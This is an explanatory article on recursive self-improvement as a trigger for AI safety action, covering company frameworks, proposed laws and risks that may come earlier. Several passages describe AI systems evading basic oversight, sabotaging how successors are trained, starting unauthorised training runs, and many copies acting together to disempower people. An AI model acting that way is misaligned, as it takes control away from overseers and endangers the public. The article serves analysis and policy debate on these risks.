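# Recursive self-improvement as a threshold for concern about AI

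## What is recursive self-improvement, and why would anyone wait for it?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. It was a thought experiment for decades, but by 2026 it had become both an aim and a worry for leading AI companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI published its progress while its chief scientist warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown.

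Many people treat RSI as a threshold, meaning a level of capability at which someone has said they will act. Some company policies and proposed laws use it this way. The rough reasoning is that people can manage AI that people build, but should stop or restrain AI that builds itself. That plan works only if enough time remains to act once AI reaches the threshold.

### From one program to a whole laboratory

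The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability that leaves human intelligence far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

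The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* but omits the end of Good's sentence, a proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge includes the proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good nonetheless opened his 1965 abstract with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

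Good's loop also can't start until a machine beats people at everything, so anyone who waited for his explosion before acting would first have to let a superhuman machine be built.

Yudkowsky's idea of a "seed AI" lowered the level of intelligence at which self-improvement could begin. *Seed AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a program that improves itself by "recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention". It might begin with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds. At first, it would work on small parts of itself for which its programmers had supplied a clear measure of success.

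Current AI does not fit this picture well. A large language model is mostly a set of weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can improve it much by editing lines of code. To get a substantially better model, a developer usually trains another one, which takes data, software, many chips and a lot of electricity. The system that improves itself today is therefore a whole laboratory of staff, computers and AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The staff use this year's model to help make next year's. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that this is not new. "We have already, for years, been using these models in supportive roles," he said (Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026).

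The move from program to laboratory makes recursive self-improvement harder to wait for. A single program either rewrites itself or does not, but a laboratory hands its work over to AI task by task, over years, so there may be no particular day on which recursive self-improvement begins.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Making one starts with ideas. For example, a researcher may suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. The team assembles the data, writes the code, and trains a few small models with and without the change to compare their scores. Many ideas fail at this stage. Those that pass go through larger tests, and the best are used in the main training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's weights over weeks or months. Staff watch the run for crashes,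 test the finished model for skill and dangerous behaviour, and decide whether to release it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, from the research group Epoch AI, divides it more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and scores each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. OpenAI has used the same scheme on its own staff. A Chinese news report on OpenAI's figures, *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* (龙, 2026), lists the six categories as deciding what to do, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing the results, and communicating findings and decisions.

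AI systems have taken over these steps in roughly the order that researchers expected. When Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers, they thought engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they expected coding to go first. It did. Running experiments towards a fixed goal has followed. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude must speed up some code that trains a small AI model, without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude averaged about a threefold speed-up. By April 2026 it was getting about fifty-twofold, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The size of the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code contains, so the comparison between models says more than the number does.)

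AI agents have been slower to take over choosing what to work on. 龙 reports that at OpenAI, decisions about what to do and whether to continue or stop made up only a small part of the agents' output. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), has "the jagged frontier" in its title because coding agents speed up research but still perform unevenly.

Automating AI research doesn't remove the need for computing power. An agent can write a training script in minutes, but the training run still needs chips and takes weeks. AI systems can find ways to get more out of each chip, which may be one of the most valuable things they do, but data centres still have to be built. Anthropic expects that if AI did all the research, the pace would depend on the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods.

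### Degrees of the loop

In the weakest degree of recursive self-improvement, AI helps researchers. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the code into their text editors. Without the chatbots, the same people would have done the same work more slowly.

A stronger version has AI do most of the work under human direction. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment of this kind on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed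 every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

The next stage is a laboratory in which AI does everything except approve the work. This already happens on a small scale: an agent finds a fault, writes a repair and tests it, and an engineer accepts the change. For a whole model, agents would pick the ideas, run the experiments and plan the successor, and a committee would read a summary and approve it. The value of that approval depends on how much the committee can check. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they go in. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But a person who relies on one AI's review to approve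 another AI's work has delegated part of the approval as well.

In the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement, AI develops new AI without needing people. A model trains and tests its successor, then hands over the computers so the successor can start on the next model. Nobody has built this. Anthropic describes it as a future in which Claude continuously improves later versions of Claude. People might still watch the process, but it would not need their approval to continue.

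"AI research automation", the share of AI development work that AI systems do, is a better term for anything short of AI systems designing and building AI themselves. In practice, people use "RSI" for nearly any point on this scale. Fortune notes that some leading companies apply the term whenever AI feeds into model improvement, while others reserve it for fully autonomous work. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI describing "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", while Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet". These statements don't necessarily conflict, because the companies may define RSI differently. The definition also determines whether Claude's work at Anthropic counts as RSI. In September 2026, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's research and development work, where "leading" meant that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction,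 under supervision.

Even a careful definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) can shift in meaning. Anthropic defines it strictly, as a system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". Yet in its description of a world with full RSI, people still handle oversight, validation and verification, which sounds more like approving the work than being absent from it. Two people who both promise to act "when we reach RSI" could mean moments years apart, and on the loosest reading the moment has already passed.

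### The case for waiting

There are good reasons to wait for recursive self-improvement, and the plainest is that it gives lawmakers a specific activity to regulate. A law against dangerous AI has to define which AI is dangerous, and experts disagree about that. Lawmakers could instead ban letting AI systems build their own successors. Only developers with very large data centres can do this at the frontier, and the ban would not affect a hospital that uses a model to read scans.

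Recursive self-improvement also raises a particular concern about speed. Legislatures, courts and safety testers work at a human pace, and human involvement still partly limits AI development to that pace. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that as AI does more of the research "it gets faster, because AI operates just much, much more quickly" than people do. He called the push towards full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Someone can share his view of where the danger lies without wanting to wait for recursive self-improvement, but anyone who does want to wait must hold a similar view.

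A rule from computing called Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applies to its own organisation, shows why the last bit of human work could matter so much. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work, *s* times faster than people would, and people do the rest at the old pace. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does its share of the research 10,000 times faster than humans, automating 90% of the work makes the whole about 10 times faster, automating 99% makes it about 99 times faster, and automating all of it makes it 10,000 times faster. Nearly all the acceleration comes from automating the last 1%, so RSI looks like an abrupt jump. If AI is only 100 times faster, the same three shares give speedups of about 9, 50 and 100, which is a more gradual increase. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and waiting for chips would lower all of them because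 AI researchers would have to wait too. Still, someone who expects the abrupt jump has a real reason to treat RSI as the threshold for concern.

Another reason to wait is that stopping sooner would mean losing useful work. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that a current model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project called Glasswing. The supervision experiment was itself safety research, so a halt in 2025 would have prevented some of the work that might make a later halt unnecessary. Favaro and Clark also worry that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". But they accept only part of the case for waiting. They think an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing, want a way to verify one, and expect that Anthropic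 would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

RSI might also never come. Progress could flatten because good research judgment does not emerge from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. Favaro and Clark consider this unlikely. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is more doubtful that RSI is close. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), he listed four conditions for models to build improved successors and said that all remain unmet. If progress stalls, those who stopped early will have given up real benefits to prevent something that was not going to happen. Some people add that there would be warnings before RSI, since systems will be fairly good at improving themselves, and cause fairly serious trouble, before they are very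 good at it.

### What waiting requires

These arguments make RSI a reasonable threshold for concern, but they do not show that this threshold leaves time to act. Four more things have to be true for that.

1. **No grave danger comes earlier.** If AI systems can do irreversible harm while people still direct the research, a response that begins at RSI begins too late for that harm.
2. **People recognise the crossing.** Someone with the power to act has to know that it has happened, or is about to, and has to be believed.
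3. **Enough time remains afterwards.** Between the crossing and the moment when human action can no longer change the outcome lies the window for intervention. The response has to fit inside it.
4. **The means of intervention still work.** People must still be able to contain the system, which means limiting what it can reach or affect while it runs, or to shut it down, including any copies.

The two conditions about timing can be combined. Let *d* be the delay before anyone recognises the crossing, *r* the time it takes to decide and act, and *W* the length of the window for intervention. Waiting can work only if *d* + *r* < *W*. A longer window allows for slower recognition, and a government with a rehearsed plan can act within a shorter one. If nobody recognises the crossing until the window has closed, even a good plan will not help.

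Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the wider problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that a widening gap is not yet a disaster, because the safeguards may still be more than adequate. They also argue that control can become inadequate well before AI surpasses people in every domain, if developers deploy more limited systems widely enough or connect them to important decisions. This bears directly on the first condition, which Good's argument does not address because his machine is superhuman from the start.

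The argument for waiting requires all four conditions to hold. Even an excellent alarm can't prevent harm that happens before it goes off, and a year's notice doesn't help if nobody can switch the system off. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding and the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. They are probably not independent, because slow progress would make the crossing easier to see, the window longer and the system easier to stop. Depending on how the conditions are related, the chance could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

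It also matters which degree of automation people are waiting for. If AI does everything except approve the next model, someone inside the laboratory can refuse approval, and if the refusal holds, the model does not get built. Once AI can run the whole process without people, anyone who wants to stop it has to do so from outside, by cutting off the AI's computers, power or access to the world.

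## Where have companies and governments drawn the line?

Companies that build frontier models have set most of the existing thresholds. They publish them in safety frameworks, which also state what the company will do if it reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a framework. Governments have mostly produced bills, appeals and voluntary agreements.

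Four large American developers set out their self-improvement thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Some of these thresholds can be met before AI progress speeds up, for example when a model could do a researcher's job, while others are met only once progress has sped up.

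| Company and level | Trigger | Leading or lagging | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as a very good mid-career assistant for every researcher would, compared with 2024 | Leading | Meet OpenAI's "High" security standard |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a model generation in one fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Leading (agent); lagging (speed) | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a "Critical" standard |
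| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or progress is twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Leading (replacement); mostly lagging (speed) | Carry out planned security, monitoring and alignment work and publish risk reports with outside review; delay development only in certain competitive situations |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Lagging | Approve a safety case before external or high-risk internal use; security level 3 recommended |
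| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Leading | Approve the same kind of safety case; security level 4 recommended for the whole field |
| Amazon, automated AI R&D | The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the making of dangerous frontier models | Leading | Keep the model from public deployment until it has appropriate safeguards |

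### What the triggers measure

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when its effect equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can recursively self-improve, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. A model meets this standard if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and the pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is moving from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks.

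OpenAI designed "High" as an early-warning threshold. Large investments in safety research, operations and security have to be in place by the time a model reaches "Critical", so OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on them at "High". However, the only specific requirement it lists for self-improvement at "High" is security controls. For cybersecurity, "High" also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. The lack of a matching requirement for self-improvement is odd, since AI research is what a company would use such a model for internally. OpenAI does list a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model can also act alone for long periods.

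Another problem is the word "superhuman." *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on a discussion forum, points out that models already beat people at some narrow tasks, so OpenAI should specify what would count as a superhuman research scientist. This seems right. Only the speed test includes a number, so OpenAI has to use its own judgment to decide when the agent test, the earlier of the two signs, has been met.

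Anthropic's test for replacing researchers is more concrete: its models must be able to substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. For its speed test, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

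"Twice" here means two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which a developer uses 3 times as much computing and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double speed needs a gain of about 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that. The phrase "observe or expect" also allows Anthropic to act on a forecast, as well as on progress it has already observed.

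Google puts no number on its speed test. Progress has to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Google can use its own records of how fast its research is moving to judge this. To leave a margin, Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main levels, which flag a model that might reach a main level before the next full assessment. In April 2026 it also added a lower level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it is aware enough of its own deployment, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This level doesn't depend on research skill, so a model could reach it long before it could replace a research team.

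Anthropic has a comparable threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. It expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they might manipulate how their successors are trained. Neither company calls these self-improvement thresholds, but they cover part of the same danger at an earlier stage.

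### How Anthropic's threshold moved

Anthropic has revised its line more often than the others. The 2023 version of its policy had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint for further testing, and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the new threshold in two. The lower one covered AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the upper one covered AI that could dramatically accelerate progress.

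By July 2026, Anthropic had removed the entry-level step. A model that could do the work of all Anthropic's junior researchers but not its senior ones would now cross the automated research threshold only if progress also doubled. Anthropic concedes that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards, but it has not added them.

The July revision addressed a narrower question that the April wording had left open. Suppose AI tools make research much faster, but new ideas get harder to find and chips get scarcer, so the overall rate of progress stays the same. In Anthropic's units, progress without AI might have fallen from a gain of 9 a year to a gain of 3, with AI tools bringing it back up to 9. The rate is then three times what it would be without the tools, but no higher than the company's own past rate. Anthropic decided that this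 would not count as a crossing, because the rate might continue to stay flat.

Anthropic's reasoning is fair if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress. The company says it intends the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But under the revision, AI could do most of Anthropic's research, with people understanding less and less of it, without triggering the speed test, as long as the overall pace held steady. People who worry more about control than speed would want a different test.

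Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it gave up its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a particular threshold unless it could be certain of safety. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's current policy gives the same reason and adds that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

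### What happens at the threshold

OpenAI's "Critical" level has the strictest response of the four. The company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it has not published what those would be for self-improvement. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the "Critical" rule is worded almost identically. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

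OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to this finding and to a recent security incident. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also put its largest planned run on hold and stopped many other tasks until staff could move them to more secure systems. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the strictest security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating, the company's first, and presented stronger safeguards for release.

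So OpenAI did slow down, and gave up a lot to do so, but "halt further development" did not mean stopping all work on the model. A halt for self-improvement could be harder to carry out. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so the models that crossed the threshold might also be building the safeguards needed to end the halt.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model (one past the automated research threshold) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about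 to, can make a strong safety argument. It would then delay until its own argument matched theirs. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but does not promise to.

Anthropic's unconditional plans are mostly for monitoring and securing its internal work. An "eyes on everything" system would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also plans a set of ambitious security projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers. It would test its models' alignment systematically and publish a report on all of this, which at least one independent outside party would review.

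Google's policy requires less than a halt but addresses the self-improvement loop more directly. Once a model passes either research threshold, Google's internal reviewers must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before anyone uses the model for "high-risk internal deployment", which includes automating AI research. Google exempts further development of the model from this requirement. It also promises a full capability assessment only before the model's first external release, so it could in principle use the model for internal research before fully assessing it.

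By contrast, Amazon's rule concerns public deployment. That makes sense for a model that could help a stranger build a weapon, but not for self-improvement, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it.

The companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards and the leadership can approve or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on a risk assessment, and outside reviewers can publish disagreements but cannot block the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomes the new lower levels but calls the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. The critique of OpenAI's red line adds that self-improvement was the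 only category with no outside evaluators in the safety report for GPT-5.5, although independent groups had tested the model's biological and cybersecurity skills.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called that framework "the foundation" of its approach while publishing a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a risk tier for loss of control but none specifically for self-improvement. The revision will have to deal with OpenAI's aim of "building an automated AI researcher". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, lists this as part of the company's first goal, along with finding ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop. If the automated researcher turned out to be superhuman, it would be the leading sign of "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework.

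In November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposed "evolving limits" and a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing "successive capability thresholds". Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but neither principle sets a level at which anyone would have to stop. Both also concern how capable AI is, so they would apply equally to a system that people had designed by hand.

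### The red line on human approval

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". The proposed limit covers building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

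This rule against AI improving itself without human approval is a red line that nobody may cross, whereas company thresholds mostly trigger extra safeguards. It applies regardless of a model's speed or skill, so even a modest model would violate it by retraining itself without permission. The rule would still allow a superhuman model to improve itself if people approved each change. Its weakness is that a committee can approve changes it is unable to check.

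Joshua Clymer, Isabella Duan, Chris Cundy and colleagues took up this problem in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). They observed that the criteria for meaningful human approval were still unclear, and recommended four safeguards for the point when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even as AI takes over those processes.
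2. They should have robust tools to detect AI agents that seriously misuse the company's computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. They should quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that come from automated research.
4. They should be secure enough to prevent outsiders and insiders from stealing critical AI software if rapid improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

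The first safeguard makes approval meaningful, since people can't properly approve a process they don't understand. It is also the hardest to verify. The other three resemble measures that companies have since partly adopted. Anthropic's logging plan could reveal an unauthorised training run, and Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model past one of its main thresholds poses an unmitigated and material risk to the public. Clymer and colleagues would apply their safeguards earlier than the companies apply most of theirs, because their threshold, "significantly automate", falls well short of replacing the whole research staff.

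The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is also trying to draw a line that fits how laboratories work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. If the line depends on the configuration, the same model could be acceptable as a coding assistant but unacceptable as the manager of a training run. To apply such a line, a regulator would need to see how the laboratory uses its models internally.

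### Bills, appeals and accords

American law barely addresses these thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds. This gives the companies' promises some legal force without making them stricter.

The most sweeping proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. According to a November article in the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would apply whether or not AI had begun to build AI. According to the article's headline, the bill would criminalise today's AI. Opponents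 mean this as an objection, but a supporter who thinks recursive self-improvement is too late a trigger might see it as the purpose of the precursor list.

*Reason* also reported that Casar wants a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement itself and called it a priority for the next Congress, which first meets in January 2027. This is the American proposal that targets recursive self-improvement most directly, but its effect would depend on how the term is defined. A narrow definition would not affect current work, while a broad one would ban the daily work of every leading laboratory.

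Outside the United States, heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, an appeal with no legal force, on 28 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, responded the same day. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026), its policy director welcomed the leaders' recognition that companies cannot manage the risks alone and their call for an international governance institution, but said "we need more". Brakel wanted countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, had urged the same earlier that month. The leaders' appeal therefore seems to have contained no such limit, or at least none that satisfied Brakel.

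On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November, so the name doesn't refer to a threshold. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Amazon, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. These commitments are tied to calendar dates rather than to RSI, and none that Reuters described becomes stricter if AI starts to build its own successors.

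### How early each line takes effect

The lines fall into a rough order by how much of AI development has passed to AI.

| Stage | Lines that apply | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Any stage, including now | The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; Brakel's and Türk's immediate limits; the White House Accord | A legal pause if the bill passes; political pressure; safety teams and auditors |
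| AI is a strong assistant | OpenAI's "High" | Better security |
| AI does much of the work | The safeguards of Clymer and colleagues; Anthropic's sabotage threshold | Understanding, monitoring and disclosure |
| AI has clearly sped up progress | Google's acceleration level; Anthropic's doubling; OpenAI's fivefold speed-up | A safety case; planned safeguards and conditional delay; a halt |
| AI can do all the research | The replacement or automation tests of Anthropic, Google and Amazon; OpenAI's superhuman agent | As in the first table |
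| AI improves AI without approval | The 2024 red line | A prohibition that nobody enforces |

Some of these placements are uncertain. Google's stealth level could apply at almost any stage, and Casar's ban could go in nearly any row until he publishes a definition. A small system that improved itself without permission would cross the 2024 red line at an early stage.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how far apart the speed tests are. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, it would have to take over at least half the work to double the pace of research, as in Anthropic's test, and at least four fifths to reach the fivefold pace in OpenAI's. These figures are not predictions, because chips, hiring and better ideas also affect the pace, and the two companies measure progress differently. They suggest that Anthropic's speed test would be met well before OpenAI's. But OpenAI's test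 obliges the company to halt, while Anthropic's leads to a delay only if its competitors' behaviour meets the conditions.

OpenAI also has no level between its two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the first when it gives every researcher the equivalent of a capable assistant, and the second when it can do the research alone or has made it five times faster for months. Between the two, the framework's only specific requirement for this category is to keep the model secure.

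## Could AI become dangerous before it can improve itself?

AI could do grave harm in at least four ways before it can recursively improve itself, though people who wait for that threshold before worrying assume it can't. People could misuse a capable model, for example to hack or to design weapons. Very many copies of an AI system, each about as able as a person, could act together against people. Institutions could come to depend on AI until people lose their influence over them. And human researchers could build a dangerously capable system by the usual method of training larger models with more data and more chips.

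Self-improvement is usually a fairly small part of lists of AI risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treats self-improvement as one of three topics under misalignment.

### Misuse, and what Mythos found

Misuse takes only a few steps, and none of them requires the model to have aims of its own or to be good at AI research. A developer trains a general-purpose model, which turns out to have a dangerous skill. Someone who wants to do harm gets access by subscribing, stealing the weights, or waiting for a similar model that anyone can download. That person then attacks a target whose defenders aren't ready. Grey and Segerie worry that AI might let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money.

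Hacking is the clearest case so far. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in widely used video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Developers have since patched all three.

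Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. A company that makes a model better at programming therefore also makes it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software first. It also expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who don't care about using them safely. By October 2026 it was offering later Mythos models to security professionals it had vetted.

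The Mythos findings are evidence of a dangerous skill rather than of harm, since defenders got the results first. Anthropic did not think it had reached RSI, either when it announced the model or afterwards. OpenAI gave its first "Critical" rating to its model Astra, for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. Both companies developed models with a skill they considered too dangerous to release without new safeguards before reaching RSI, the threshold that many people are waiting for.

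### Why hacking came before research

Hacking and AI research both depend on coding, so progress in one tends to bring progress in the other, but hacking requires less reliability because an attacker needs only one attempt to work. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 700 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. Developing a new model without people requires nearly every step to go right. If the project has 50 steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, with no corrections, the chance that they all go right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real attempts are less independent, because copies of one model share the same blind spots, and researchers can repeat a step if they notice that it failed. Still, a fairly unreliable model can be dangerous at hacking long before any model can run a laboratory.

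Hacking also gives faster and clearer feedback than AI research. A model learns within minutes whether a break-in worked, but it may not learn whether a research idea was worth pursuing until after an expensive training run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a matching pattern among agents in early 2026. When progress was easy to check, as it is in finding vulnerabilities, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at challenges that called for strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

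For other kinds of harm, RSI could come first. Making a biological weapon requires materials, laboratory work and tests that nobody can run on a computer, whereas much AI research already happens on computers. A model could also become an excellent AI researcher and begin RSI while it is still poor at stealth and deception.

Research skill can be harmful even without self-improvement, because a model that automates research in general can automate weapons research too. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, in any domain, was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. That finding doesn't show that the risk was high. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not Mythos.

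### Many copies of something no smarter than a person

Good's argument assumed a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Holden Karnofsky assumes much less in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where he imagines AIs with "human-like skills" that seek to disempower humanity and have a population about as large as humanity's, or larger. He calls that "a civilization-level problem", even if no single copy is a genius.

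In one scenario, a developer trains a single AI system of roughly human ability. Training is expensive, but copying the result is quick. The developer, its customers or the system itself then start many copies, which work without sleep and can share what they learn almost instantly. If the copies have a common aim that conflicts with human interests, they can divide up the work of getting money, computers and human helpers until people can't dislodge them. An overview of Karnofsky's writing on his blog, Cold Takes, lists weaponry and persuasion among the abilities that would matter but identifies quick copying as the crucial one. Karnofsky claims only that AI could defeat humanity if, for whatever reason, it had that goal.

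The chips used to train a language model could then run many copies of it. Training takes about 6 calculations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while running the model takes about 2 for each token it reads or writes. So the chips that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens could then process about 60 trillion in the same time. If a year of one person's work corresponds to 100 million tokens, that is 600,000 years of work. For a model trained in three months, this is like employing 2.4 million people for the next three months.

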